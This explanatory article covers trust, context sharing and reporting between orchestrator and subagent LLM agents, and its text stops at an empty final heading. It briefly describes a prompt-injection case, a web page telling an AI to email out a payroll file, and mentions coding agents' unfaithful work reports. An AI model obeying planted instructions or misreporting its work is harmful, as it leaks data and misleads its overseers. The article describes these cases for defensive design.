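# Trust and information sharing between subagents in multi-agent LLM systems

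## What is a subagent, and what does it mean to trust one?

A subagent is an agent that another agent starts or calls to do part of its task. The agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results is the orchestrator, sometimes called the supervisor, manager or parent. Anthropic's guide *Building multi-agent systems* describes such a system as several copies of a model that run in separate conversations while ordinary code coordinates them. Programming assistants routinely use subagents, and companies also use them for research and customer support. Designers must decide how much each subagent may know and do, and how far the orchestrator should rely on its results.

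### Agents, context and tool calls

A language model on its own only produces text. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any action that the surrounding program can carry out for the model, such as a web search, a database query or an edit to a file. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names the tool and gives its inputs. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces either another tool call or a final answer, which ends the loop.

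A model's context is all the text it has available when it produces its next output, including the designer's instructions, the user's request and every earlier tool call with its result. The model's only other source of information is what it learned in training. In *Subagents*, Willison compares the context to working memory. He puts the usual limit at about a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and adds that benchmarks often show better results below 200,000. An agent that reads forty files to find one function keeps the text of all forty in its context for the rest of the job. The practical reason for using a subagent is that it can read the files in its own context and send back the name of the function.

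### How an orchestrator uses a subagent

Suppose a company asks its orchestrator to prepare next quarter's staffing budget and email it to the finance team. The orchestrator has a payroll subagent that reads the salary database, a research subagent that reads the web, and an email subagent that sends messages.

An orchestrator starts a subagent with a tool call, just as it would use any other tool. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, part of the manual for the company's agent-building toolkit, describes how this works. The orchestrator calls the Agent tool and writes a prompt, something like "Find the total salary cost for engineering and sales next quarter, and return one figure per department." The program opens a new conversation with the subagent's standing instructions, the prompt and the list of tools the subagent may use, and then runs the loop. The payroll subagent might try six queries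 and correct an error in the third, but the orchestrator receives only the subagent's last message, much as it would receive a search result. The orchestrator may wait for this message or carry on and receive it later.

The prompt matters a great deal because the new conversation contains neither the orchestrator's history nor the results of its earlier tool calls. If the user mentioned an hour ago that six engineers are about to leave, the payroll subagent won't have that information unless the orchestrator includes it in the prompt. Willison prints a real prompt from a session in which he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to highlight changed characters in a darker colour on a page that compares two versions of a text. Claude Code started a subagent to find the relevant code, and its prompt listed four things to look for and directories and keywords to try. The prompt did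 not mention the darker colour. The subagent returned file names and line numbers, which were all the orchestrator needed to start editing.

An isolated subagent starts with only the task description written for it, though in practice it also has its standing instructions and, in Claude Code, usually a file of project notes. A forked subagent starts with a copy of the orchestrator's whole conversation. Designers disagree about how much of that conversation a subagent should have.

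### From tool to collaborator

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, distinguishes "atomic execution", in which an agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, from "open-ended delegation", in which it may break up an objective and pursue sub-goals of its own. These are two ends of a range. A tool-style subagent gets a narrow request, returns a result and makes few other decisions. A collaborator-style subagent shares the background, makes its own decisions and may exchange messages with other agents.

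A tool-style payroll subagent takes a department and a quarter and returns a number. A collaborator-style one would also have information about what the budget is for. It might identify that a hiring freeze makes last quarter's figures a poor guide, request a wage forecast from the research subagent, and propose a different way of doing the estimate. The collaborator-style subagent is more useful if its judgement is good, but it also gives somebody more to check.

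Commercial products fall at different points along this range. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* lets developers choose between "agents as tools", where a manager agent calls specialists and stays responsible for the answer, and handoffs, where a specialist takes over the conversation with the user. (More broadly, a hand-off is any transfer of a task or its result from one agent to another.) Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature, off by default, that is closer to the collaborator end. The agents in a team message each other directly, dispute each other's findings and pick up unassigned jobs from a shared list. An ordinary Claude Code subagent is a mixed case. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, it reports to the agent that started it, which seems tool-like, but by default it can also start its own subagents, down to three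 layers below the main conversation.

### Three things a designer sets

The range is a convenient shorthand, but it combines three settings that a designer can choose separately: autonomy (what the subagent may decide), context (how much background it gets), and data and permissions (what it may read and change).

Claude Code's built-in Explore subagent, used in Willison's example, is largely free to choose where to look, but it has very little background and no tools for editing files. A designer could also want a subagent with full context and read-only access. For example, the orchestrator could copy the entire budget discussion into the prompt of a reviewing subagent that has only reading tools. The reviewer would then have all the information about the plan but be unable to change any of its figures. A fork does not achieve this by itself, because it inherits its parent's tools as well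 as its conversation. The opposite combination is also common. An email subagent may have no information about the budget in its context and still be able to send the budget to anyone.

Here is one cautious way to set the three subagents in the staffing example.

| Subagent | What it may decide | Background it gets | What it may read and change |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Payroll | How to query the database | The departments, the quarter, known joiners and leavers | Reads salary tables; changes nothing |
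| Research | Which pages to search for and read | The question, without company figures | Reads the public web; changes nothing |
| Email | Nothing of substance | The final text | Sends to the finance team's address only |

The designer chooses these settings separately, but their effects can overlap. Suppose the payroll subagent returns a list of individual salaries instead of a total. The list is now in the orchestrator's context, and any subagent forked after that point has it too, even if it lacks permission to open the database. Tomašev and colleagues point out more generally that tasks which need a lot of context expose more private information.

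Tool lists can also be misleading, because a subagent without a file-editing tool may still be able to change files, or a database, by running commands. Anthropic's manual gives the example of a subagent that should only read from a database but needs the command line to do so. To keep it from changing the data, a small script checks each command before it runs and blocks any that contain words such as INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE.

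### Two kinds of trust

Trusting a subagent can mean believing what it reports or doing what it requests. The orchestrator believes the payroll subagent when it puts the subagent's salary total into the budget without checking it. It acts on a request when the subagent's report ends with "please give me write access to the salary table" and it grants the access. One kind of trust does not justify the other. Even if a research subagent were always right about wage inflation, that would be no reason to let it choose who receives the budget.

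Claude Code makes roughly this distinction. It puts a header on each subagent's report stating that any instructions or claims of approval inside are the subagent's own words and carry no authority from the user. The header is only more text in the orchestrator's context, so it cannot guarantee that the orchestrator will ignore a bad request. The session's permission checks are a firmer protection, because any tool call the report leads to still has to pass them. Neither measure checks whether the salary total is correct.

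Messages sent downwards have a similar limit. A Claude Code subagent treats messages from the agent that started it as normal direction for its task, but no agent's message counts as the user's approval when an action is waiting for permission.

Trust also comes in degrees. Tomašev and colleagues define it as the delegating agent's degree of belief that another agent can carry out a task within the stated limits and in line with the intent behind them, and they say this belief should match the other agent's actual abilities. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) divides trust into strength, scope and revocability. Strength is how readily one agent accepts another's claims, scope is the information and actions this opens up, and revocability is how quickly someone can withdraw the permissions. For example, an orchestrator could accept every figure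 from the payroll subagent (high strength), but only for department totals (narrow scope), and cut off its database access as soon as the budget is finished (high revocability).

A designer can narrow the scope in several ways. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on authorisation for AI agents, describes delegation that covers only some actions or resources, applies only under certain conditions (for instance, that the data belongs to a given region), or can be passed on only a fixed number of times.

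As for revocability, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, propose making the withdrawal automatic. In their scheme a controller keeps running scores for several aspects of an agent's trustworthiness, updates them after each check of the agent's work, and decides afresh at every step which permissions the agent holds. Old evidence fades, and a failure weighs more than a success. If an agent passes a share ρ of its checks, and each failure counts ω times as much as a success, the score settles at

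T = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ)).

With ω set to 3, an agent that passes 90% of its checks ends up with a score of 0.75, and one that passes 30% ends up with about 0.13. A permission that required a score of 0.5 would therefore lapse as the agent's work deteriorated, without anyone intervening. However, the scheme assumes that the check is informative. The program can check a salary total by running the sum again, but it is much less obvious how to check a summary of the job market.

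### What each subagent could get wrong or give away

The payroll subagent's most likely mistake is to return a plausible number that answers a slightly different question. It might return monthly cost where the budget needs quarterly cost, leave out employer taxes, or count people who have already left. It could also disclose too much. Xu and colleagues use a very similar scenario, in which one agent asks another for a project team's personnel cost to plan next quarter's budget. The task needs only an aggregate such as total payroll, but the agent that holds the records may add names, salaries and home addresses in an effort to be helpful. Data minimisation is the rule that each part of a system receives only the data its task needs. Under this rule, the orchestrator would get one total per department, without the individual records used to calculate it.

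The research subagent might report a two-year-old wage forecast or mistake a recruiter's blog post for an official statistic. It can also leak confidential information, even though it reads only public pages, because its search terms leave the company. An outsider who saw a query about redundancy costs for forty engineers in one city could infer that the company was considering cutting those jobs.

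The research subagent is also the most exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to control an agent by planting instructions in content it reads. A page about salary trends could contain a line telling any AI system to attach the full payroll file to its next email. The research subagent has no payroll file and cannot send email, but it could copy the line into its report, and attacks can spread from agent to agent this way.

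Provenance, a record of where a piece of text came from and which sources influenced it, would help here. Without that record, nothing in the finished budget paragraph shows that the 4% pay rise came from an unknown website and the headcount from the company's own database.

The email subagent has the simplest job, but its mistakes are the hardest to undo. Tomašev and colleagues give drafting an external email as an example of a reversible action and sending it as an example of an irreversible one. The subagent could pick an all-staff list whose name resembles the finance team's, or attach the orchestrator's working notes along with the budget. Least privilege, the rule that each part of a system gets only the permissions its task needs, suggests that the subagent should be able to email only the finance team's address. That would prevent the all-staff email, but the subagent could still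 send the working notes to the finance team.

The orchestrator can also cause errors, for example by asking the payroll subagent for the wrong quarter and getting accurate figures for that quarter. It is also the only agent that reads all the reports, so its context can end up containing a list of salaries, a stranger's instruction and the means to have an email sent.

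## How much of the conversation should a subagent be given?

When an orchestrator delegates a job, its context usually holds far more background than the job needs. In the staffing example, the orchestrator might call the payroll subagent after an hour of discussion with the user, forty search results, two abandoned drafts of the budget and a decision to leave out contractors. The subagent needs to know about that decision, but not most of the rest. However, the orchestrator has to select the background before the work starts, when it is hard to tell which details will matter. Some experienced developers have argued for avoiding the selection by having the program copy the whole conversation, and others for passing down only a short task description.

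### The case for sharing everything

*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) is the best-known argument for sharing. It comes from Cognition, the company that makes the programming agent Devin. Yan imagines an orchestrator building a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The orchestrator asks one subagent for the moving background and another for the bird. The first misunderstands its task and produces scenery that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second returns a bird that moves nothing like the one in the game, and the orchestrator has to combine two pieces that don't fit.

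Yan recommends sharing "full agent traces", the complete record of messages, tool calls and results. Yan thinks giving both subagents the user's original request isn't enough, because in a real product the request is rarely a single message. The user has answered questions along the way, and the orchestrator has read files and run searches to decide how to divide the work. Any of those details could change what a subtask means.

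Two subagents that start from the same history and work at the same time could still draw the bird and the background in clashing styles, because neither can see the other's work. Yan explains that "actions carry implicit decisions". A subagent that draws a bird in pixel art has settled the art style of the whole game without anyone having discussed it. The budget could go wrong in the same way if the payroll subagent counts two half-time employees as one person and the research subagent reports bonuses per employee. Each figure would be correct, but multiplying them would give the wrong total for bonuses.

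Yan concluded that designers should normally use a single agent with one continuous context. For jobs too long to fit in that context, they could add a model that compresses the history into key events and decisions. The essay is therefore partly an argument against using subagents at all, most convincing where subagents produce parts that have to fit together. Yan was more sympathetic to Claude Code's subagents of the time, which usually just answered a well-defined question. The answer to a question like "where is the login function?" constrains the rest of the project very little.

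### The case for a fresh start

The main reason to withhold background is that models tend to do worse as their contexts fill up, a decline that developers call context rot. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents, with 32,000 and then 128,000 tokens of text. Every model did worse with more text, by a median of 10.4 percentage points. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found a similar pattern when four large open-weight models searched for answers over many turns. Accuracy dropped sharply as the record of the search grew, and the models often stopped without a firm answer long before the context was full. Some of this pattern would arise simply because harder questions take longer searches, but when the models failed on easier questions, they also often stopped without a firm answer.

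Part of the explanation may lie in how a model uses its context. To produce each token, it gives the earlier tokens weights, called attention, that add up to one. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share that goes to the passage containing the answer as

a = e^s / (e^s + Σ e^(sⱼ)),

where s is that passage's score and the sⱼ are the scores of everything else. Suppose e^s is 1,000. A thousand irrelevant tokens at 0.1 each add only 100 to the denominator, which leaves the answer with 91% of the attention. Two near-copies of the answer at 900 each would cut its share to 36%.

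Liu tested this by hiding a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asking for the code. One small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was right at least 96% of the time with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler around the sentence. When sentences of the same form filled the same space, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Sentences that gave the river a different code caused most of the drop. The task is artificial, and the models in this test had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones. If the result also holds for larger models doing real work, copying a long conversation to a subagent could make it less accurate, because long working sessions are full of near-copies, such as an old salary total next to the corrected one. Liu advises removing duplicates and contradictions before worrying about length.

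Other experiments also suggest that length alone is a poor guide. *EdgeBench* (2026) ran Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 42 long tasks with a context limit of either 200,000 or a million tokens. The version with the larger limit was 5.8 points ahead after two hours and still 4.4 ahead after twelve, although both could keep notes in files. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) attributes agents' decline to the number of dependent steps they must carry out. Compressing the context made success fall faster as tasks got longer, while padding it with extra text left the rate of decline about the same. Both did worse than leaving the context alone. Discarding old material can help an agent avoid distractions, but it can also remove something the agent needs later.

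Anchoring, the tendency of early information to pull later judgements towards it, is a separate concern for reviewers. A reviewer that has read a long discussion of why the budget leaves out employer taxes may accept the omission as a settled decision when it is a mistake. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites a test by Ken Tsui in which 14 open models failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors in text from outside. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5%. A reviewer with a fresh context receives the work as outside text, so it might not have this blind spot.

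### Isolated and forked subagents

Some agent-building software now lets the designer choose between the two approaches for each subagent. *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness* (Bengre and Curme, 2026) describes how this works in deepagents, a toolkit from the company LangChain. An isolated subagent, like the payroll subagent described earlier, starts with a new conversation.

A fork begins with the same kind of tool call from the orchestrator. The program then copies the orchestrator's entire state, including the conversation. In the copy, it replaces the final tool call with a user message containing the task description and a fixed introduction that explains the copy's role. Otherwise, the copy's context would end with an unanswered request to start a subagent. The copy makes its own tool calls and reports back like any other subagent.

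Bengre and Curme recommend choosing based on the subagent's relationship to the work. They would fork a worker that continues something the orchestrator has begun. For example, an orchestrator that has traced an error to one function might give a subagent the task "Update the retry logic based on the timeout issue we identified". A fork has the whole diagnosis in its context, but an isolated subagent would have to repeat the investigation to learn what the issue was. Bengre and Curme would also fork a memory agent, which picks out decisions and preferences worth saving, because it works from the conversation itself.

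They would isolate a reviewer so that the orchestrator's diagnosis and expectations don't anchor it. Research subagents should usually start fresh too, because a question such as whether a software library changed between two versions makes sense without the conversation. Forking five of them at once would create five copies of a history that none of them needs.

Claude Code users may not realize whether a subagent has been given their conversation. Anthropic turned on forking by default during 2026, so Claude can start a fork, which is a copy of the conversation, without being asked. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that if a user only mentions a reviewer in a sentence, Claude decides whether to use it. A fork of the conversation that produced the work could then end up checking it. Typing the reviewer's name after an @ sign ensures that the intended subagent runs. Anthropic's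 *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* suggests asking for a subagent "that does not see our previous discussion". The handbook adds that "Fresh is not the same as independent". A fresh reviewer usually still loads the project's notes, so a mistake in them can mislead both the author and the reviewer.

### Reviewers and advisers at Cognition

Ten months after the Flappy Bird essay, Cognition was using several agents but still let only one make changes. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reports that the company's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each code change that Devin writes. About 58% of these bugs are severe, such as logic errors and security holes. The arrangement worked best when the coding agent and the reviewer shared no context beforehand.

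Yan gives two explanations. A reviewer without the instructions has to work backwards from the code, so it can question things the coding agent accepted, such as an insecure design that the user had asked for. The reviewer also starts without the hours of commands and failed attempts in the coding agent's context. The missing background matters later, when somebody has to decide which objections to act on. Cognition leaves that decision to the coding agent, which has the user's instructions and can reject a "bug" that the user wanted.

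Cognition reached the opposite conclusion about advice. In a setup it calls "smart friend", the agent doing the work can consult another, usually stronger, model. Cognition found it better for the working agent to send its full context, because the adviser might miss something important if it saw only part. Broad questions like "what should I do?" also worked better than narrow ones. The full context still contains only what the working agent has found, so if that agent never opened an important file, the adviser should tell it to read the file and ask again. The method worked well between leading models from different companies, but less well when Cognition's own smaller model had to decide when to ask for help.

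This fits LangChain's advice. An adviser helps continue the work, so it needs the information the working agent has, whereas a reviewer is more useful without the author's reasons. However, both companies are describing their own products, and neither published a controlled comparison. Cognition's figure of two bugs per change is hard to interpret without knowing how many bugs a reviewer with the full conversation finds and how many of the reports are false alarms.

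### What controlled tests found

Song tested the advice about reviewers more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of planted errors a reviewer found with the share of its findings that were real.

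| Reviewer's context | F1 score |
| :- | :- |
| Fresh session, finished work only | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, finished work and the original prompt | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

The fresh review clearly beat a second review in the same session. It also beat a single self-review and the fresh reviewer that had the original prompt, but by margins small enough to be chance. The comparison is also imperfect because the fresh sessions reviewed in English and the original sessions in Korean, and because Song excluded one run of self-reviews whose records might not have been unedited model output. Even the best condition found only about 27% of the errors and raised roughly two false alarms for each error it found. A new session seems the better place for a second review, but these results don't establish the large benefit from isolation that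 Cognition's account suggests.

A reviewer can also have too little information. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents on real bugs in code changes. The best agent caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before accepting a change but only 64.2% of the bugs they found afterward, partly because more of the later bugs required knowledge of the project beyond the changed lines. It probably makes sense to withhold the code author's reasoning from a reviewer but let the reviewer read the rest of the project.

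For subagents that do the work themselves, two experiments compared passing down nothing extra, everything, or a selection. *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) gave small models problems such as finding the largest category in a list of expenses. Every subagent had the full list. In the selected condition, it also had the orchestrator's correct conclusion ("Dining leads"). In the full condition, it had that conclusion plus up to 32 copies of an earlier conclusion that later entries had made wrong ("Groceries is highest"). *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 50 questions that required several steps of searching and reading files. In its selected condition, the orchestrator chose which background to pass down.

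| Test | Task only | Everything | Selected background |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Hu and Ramachandran, average of four models | 71.5% | 73.7% | 94.8% |
| Ruan and colleagues, 50 questions | 84% | 84% | 92% |

(The averages printed in *AOrchestra* are 86%, 84% and 96%, but its results for each level of difficulty work out to 42, 42 and 46 correct answers, which give the percentages in the table.)

In both tests, subagents did best when given a selection of the conversation, and did about as well with all of it as with none. I would not put much weight on the size of the advantage, because Hu and Ramachandran picked out the correct conclusion for the subagent themselves, and they call their result an upper bound on what selection can achieve. The test in *AOrchestra* is more realistic, but the advantage there was only four questions, and the researchers were testing their own system.

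The averages also hide differences between models. With 32 outdated copies, Qwen3-1.7B did 19 points worse than it did with no background at all, while the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions did 15 and 13 points better. With a single outdated copy beside the correct conclusion, all of them improved. But when the researchers left only the outdated conclusion, every model tended to follow it, even though the list of expenses still showed the right answer. The 8-billion-parameter model fell from 84% to 6%. This suggests that a fork is most dangerous when the orchestrator has just made a mistake and not yet corrected it. No model in the experiment had more than 14 billion parameters, so current commercial models may cope better.

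Selecting background well is also harder than these tests suggest. *ChainSWE* (2026) had agents fix several bugs in sequence. Their accuracy was 33% below a reference condition when they kept their raw history and 40% below it when they worked from summaries. The drop was probably larger with summaries because they left out details that turned out to matter.

### Which jobs can start fresh?

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer a more general test in *When to Use Subagents*. They draw a job as a graph of its steps, connecting an earlier step to a later one if deleting the earlier step from the history would make the later action noticeably worse. A "bridge edge" is a connection whose removal splits the graph into separate parts. Bridge edges are good places to start a subagent because little information has to pass between the parts. In the staffing example, the search for wage inflation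 connects to the rest of the job through a single percentage. Writing the budget and explaining its assumptions are connected in many ways, so one agent should probably do both.

Their results broadly fit this idea. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single agent completed 76.7% of command-line tasks, while three existing multi-agent methods completed between 67.5% and 71.5%. On everyday assistant tasks, the single agent scored 53.6%, and two of the three methods scored higher, at 59.9% and 65.9%. The researchers' method, which starts subagents only at predicted bridges, scored 75.5% on the command-line tasks and 71.8% on the everyday tasks. The methods differ in more than the context they pass down, so these results are indirect evidence about the effect of context.

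In that method a subagent also fetches earlier results when it needs them, which avoids some of the guesswork at the start. *Harness as a Language* (2026) describes a similar compromise, in which the subagent gets the previous agent's history as data that it can search with code. The weakness is that a subagent needs a reason to search, and a request for a salary total would not prompt it to look for a decision about contractors.

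### What the background costs

A fork can cost less than its length suggests because providers usually charge less for input that a model has already processed. This discount, called prompt caching, applies when a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one. According to the documentation for Mastra, another agent-building framework, a fork qualifies because it keeps its parent's instructions and tool descriptions. A fresh subagent has different instructions, so providers charge full price for its background the first time.

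Suppose the orchestrator's history is 80,000 tokens long, an isolated subagent would have to re-read 30,000 of them, and re-used input costs a tenth as much as new input. An agent sends its whole context to the model on every turn, so the inherited history costs a fork the equivalent of 8,000 new tokens per turn. The re-read material costs the isolated subagent 30,000 tokens on its first turn and the equivalent of 3,000 on each later turn.

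| Turns | Fork, total | Isolated, total |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 8,000 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 40,000 | 42,000 |
| 6 | 48,000 | 45,000 |
| 20 | 160,000 | 87,000 |

Forking is cheaper for about five turns and dearer after that. In general, if the history is H tokens long, the subagent must re-read R of them and re-used input costs a fraction c of the full price, the two cost the same after

n = R(1 − c) / (c(H − R))

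turns, which is 5.4 here. If the subagent had to re-read 60,000 tokens, the fork would stay cheaper for 27 turns. If it needed only 10,000, the fork would lose its advantage on the second turn. The calculation counts only the background and assumes that the discount still applies when the fork starts. It also assumes that both subagents use the same model, whereas a designer could give an isolated subagent a cheaper one.

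Measurements on real tasks show the same dependence on length. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) replayed records of agents' work as if each subtask had received only the earlier steps it depended on. This would have cut costs by 2% for the shortest sessions and 30% for the longest. In *RobotUse* (2026), a robot-control system that did everything in one conversation used 4.9 times as many tokens as a version with subagents. It also succeeded slightly less often, in 40.8% of 120 trials against 45.0%, a difference of only five trials. But subagents don't always save tokens. In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used three to ten times as many as a single agent on equivalent tasks, partly because they duplicated context.

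### Writing a task for a fresh subagent

Orchestrators don't always write good task descriptions. Yan reports that Cognition's manager agents wrongly assumed their subagents had the same information they did. The managers also tended to give overly detailed instructions, which backfired when they didn't know the code in detail.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends passing down a structured summary of the goals, the constraints, the decisions already made and the relevant facts. It would normally leave out drafts, internal reasoning and users' personal data. Anthropic advises restating any rule from the main conversation that the subagent must follow, and Anthropic also recommends naming the format of the answer. For the payroll subagent, a good description might read:

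> Find the total salary cost of the engineering and sales departments for January to March 2027. The finance team will use it in a staffing budget. Include employer taxes. Leave out contractors, as the user has decided. The leavers table lists six engineers who are leaving on 31 January. Don't reuse last quarter's total, because it omits bonuses. Read the salary and leavers tables and change nothing. Return one figure in dollars per department, with the query you used and any assumptions you made. If the tables disagree about who is leaving, report the disagreement instead of choosing.

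This gives the purpose, so the subagent has some basis for handling cases the orchestrator didn't foresee. It includes the decision about contractors, which the subagent could not have found in the database. It also warns about last quarter's total, so the subagent can avoid a mistake the orchestrator already made. It leaves the subagent to work out the query itself.

A reviewer needs a somewhat different description. It should get the finished budget, access to the source tables and the requirements the budget has to meet, including the exclusion of contractors, but not the discussion that led to them. The checks it is asked to run should also be concrete. Anthropic found that reviewing agents often run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success, so it recommends "Run the full test suite and report all failures" over "make sure it works". For the budget, that could mean asking the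 reviewer to recalculate every departmental total and list each one that differs.

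## What is lost when subagents report back?

The orchestrator usually sees only a subagent's final message, and so does any other subagent that later relies on its work. If the message leaves out something important, the orchestrator may have no sign that anything is missing.

Suppose the payroll subagent finds 50 engineers who cost $15,000 a month each, six of whom leave on 31 January. With 44 engineers in February and March, the quarter costs $2.07 million. But the leavers table marks two of the six departures as unconfirmed, with a note that budgets should count unconfirmed leavers as staff until the personnel department confirms them, which raises the total to $2.13 million. The subagent reads the note, works out both totals and reports, "Engineering will cost $2.07 million, allowing for six departures." The table does list six departures, so the report looks correct, but the budget is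 $60,000 too low and the email subagent is about to send it.

### How a requirement turns into a remark

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) tested what happens to this kind of qualification. Each test began with a reviewing agent that correctly found an unmet condition, such as a missing security approval for sending a document to another company. A model then rewrote the finding as a hand-off, and another agent chose an action without access to the full policy. Compression over several stages weakened or lost the condition in 97.2% of cases, and the last agent took the forbidden action in 31.9%. When the compressed hand-off kept a fixed structure, the condition weakened in 27.8% of cases and no agent took the forbidden action.

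Hand-offs that lost a requirement often still mentioned its topic. One mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality. Sun and colleagues therefore recorded each condition in four fields: an instruction to stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do in the meantime. Adding all four fields to 64 hand-offs that had led to the forbidden action in 85.2% of runs reduced the rate to zero. In a related test, the instruction to stop alone reduced the rate from 81.2% to zero, while naming only the missing item left it at 73.4%. For the budget, "do not send until personnel confirms two departures" would probably work much better than "confirmation pending".

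These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. The tasks were artificial, the researchers chose several conditions because they might weaken a finding, and the last agent's instructions let it proceed when the hand-off contained only a caveat. Telling that agent to check for authorisation also reduced forbidden actions, to 1.6%, but did not fix the hand-off for anyone else who used it.

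### The burden on the orchestrator

If the payroll subagent had returned its full transcript, the orchestrator would have had the note, but *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) explains why returning full transcripts is a bad habit. Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, had four subagents working on a program in Claude Code and agreed when the orchestrator suggested checking on them. The check returned one subagent's entire raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, instead of a brief status, and a second check did the same.

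The transcripts stayed in the orchestrator's context on every later turn. They also competed for the model's attention, so Garg doubts that larger contexts will solve the problem. On this view, subagents are useful less for their speed than for keeping failed attempts and repeated file reads out of the orchestrator's context, which has to hold the design decisions and constraints for the whole session.

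If re-used input costs a tenth of the full price, as in the earlier example, a 30,000-token transcript costs the equivalent of 150,000 full-price tokens by the end of 40 more turns. A 300-token report would cost the equivalent of 1,500 over the same period.

Garg's evidence is a single session, and the claim that the status checks were its largest cost came from the orchestrator's own account. *Towards Multi-Turn Dialog Systems for Industrial Asset Operations and Maintenance* (2026) has measurements from a different system. A supervising agent that received the output of several parallel tool calls at once used an average of 4,825 tokens per model call, compared with 3,036 for a design that planned first and then carried out the plan. The supervising agent's slowest call took 123 seconds, compared with 44 for the other design.

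Compressing material too much can also cause failures and repeated work. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) reports that in one test, compression lowered the number of code patches that applied successfully from 27 of 40 to 15 of 40. In another, agents with compressed material used more tokens repeating searches.

### Forms of report

There are several options between a one-line summary and a transcript. Here is what each would have done with the two unconfirmed departures.

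| Form of report | What reaches the orchestrator | Load on its context | What it can check |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Free summary | "Allowing for six departures" | A sentence | Almost nothing |
| Fixed fields | "Unresolved: two of six departures unconfirmed. Do not send until personnel confirms" | A short paragraph | Whether the subagent filled in every field |
| Quoted evidence with sources | The two table rows, the note and the query that found them | A few hundred tokens | Whether the rows support the total, and whether the query returns them again |
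| File it can open | The location of the saved query results and note | One line, plus whatever it opens | Anything in the file, if it looks |
| Full record of work | The note, somewhere among the queries and failed attempts | Tens of thousands of tokens, on every later turn | Every recorded step |

In a free-form summary, the subagent would have included the note only if it judged the note worth mentioning. A field for unresolved issues makes this omission less likely because the subagent has to fill it in. The subagents in *RobotUse* return the outcome and the reason for it, a current image, any choices and revisions they made, and unresolved issues.

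*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a structured field can still hide uncertainty about whether its value is correct. The entry "leavers: 6" would look the same whether the personnel department had confirmed six departures or four. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a related gap between what an agent did and the broader outcome it claims. The payroll subagent did check the leavers table, but that doesn't establish that all six people are leaving. If it quoted the rows for the two unconfirmed departures, the orchestrator could see that they were in doubt.

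Saving output to a file keeps the original without filling the context. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends doing this with bulky output and keeping only an index entry in context, so that a later agent can consult the source instead of a lossy summary. If the save fails, the program should return an explicit error, because otherwise the orchestrator would have a pointer to a missing file. Subagents can also use files to pass work to each other. In *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, the orchestrator sends each file to the next subagent without reading it. This keeps the orchestrator's context small, but it can't catch a mistake in the file.

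Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *What Should Agents Say?*, compared several kinds of message between small Qwen3 models and found that none was best in every setting. Passing on only the conclusion worked fairly well in a fixed sequence of planner, critic, refiner and solver, where each agent's role made clear how to use the previous output. It worked much worse when two agents each had half of the documents, because each needed the other's evidence. They then tried messages with separate fields for the action taken or needed, the evidence behind it, and the result. With the 32-billion-parameter model, these messages scored 61.5 for word overlap with the correct answers on one set of questions and used 4,821 tokens per problem. A system that kept every message in full scored 50.1 and used 8,857 tokens.

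*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on long search and research tasks. Eight agents attempted the same task separately, and another agent combined their work using either their final answers, a summary of each attempt, or the final answers plus tools to search and open the full records. The table gives each method's average score over six sets of tasks and its extra cost as a share of the cost of the eight attempts.

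| What the combining agent received | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3.5-122B | MiniMax-M2.5 | Extra cost |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Final answers | 42.6 | 52.8 | 54.9 | 3.7% |
| Summaries | 41.2 | 51.7 | 53.9 | 41% |
| Searchable full records | 47.9 | 55.8 | 57.3 | 5.7% |

Summaries scored slightly below the bare answers on average, mainly because they left out detail that long written reports needed. Producing them also required a model to read each long record. Searchable records did best with all three models.

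However, Lee and colleagues were testing their own method, and their setting had an advantage that most orchestrators lack. Eight answers to one question will often disagree, and the combining agent can use those disagreements to decide where to look, which it can't do with a single payroll total. It therefore seems sensible for a subagent to return a short report with fields for unresolved issues and stop conditions, along with the few lines of evidence that its conclusion depends on and the location of everything else.

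### The data processing inequality

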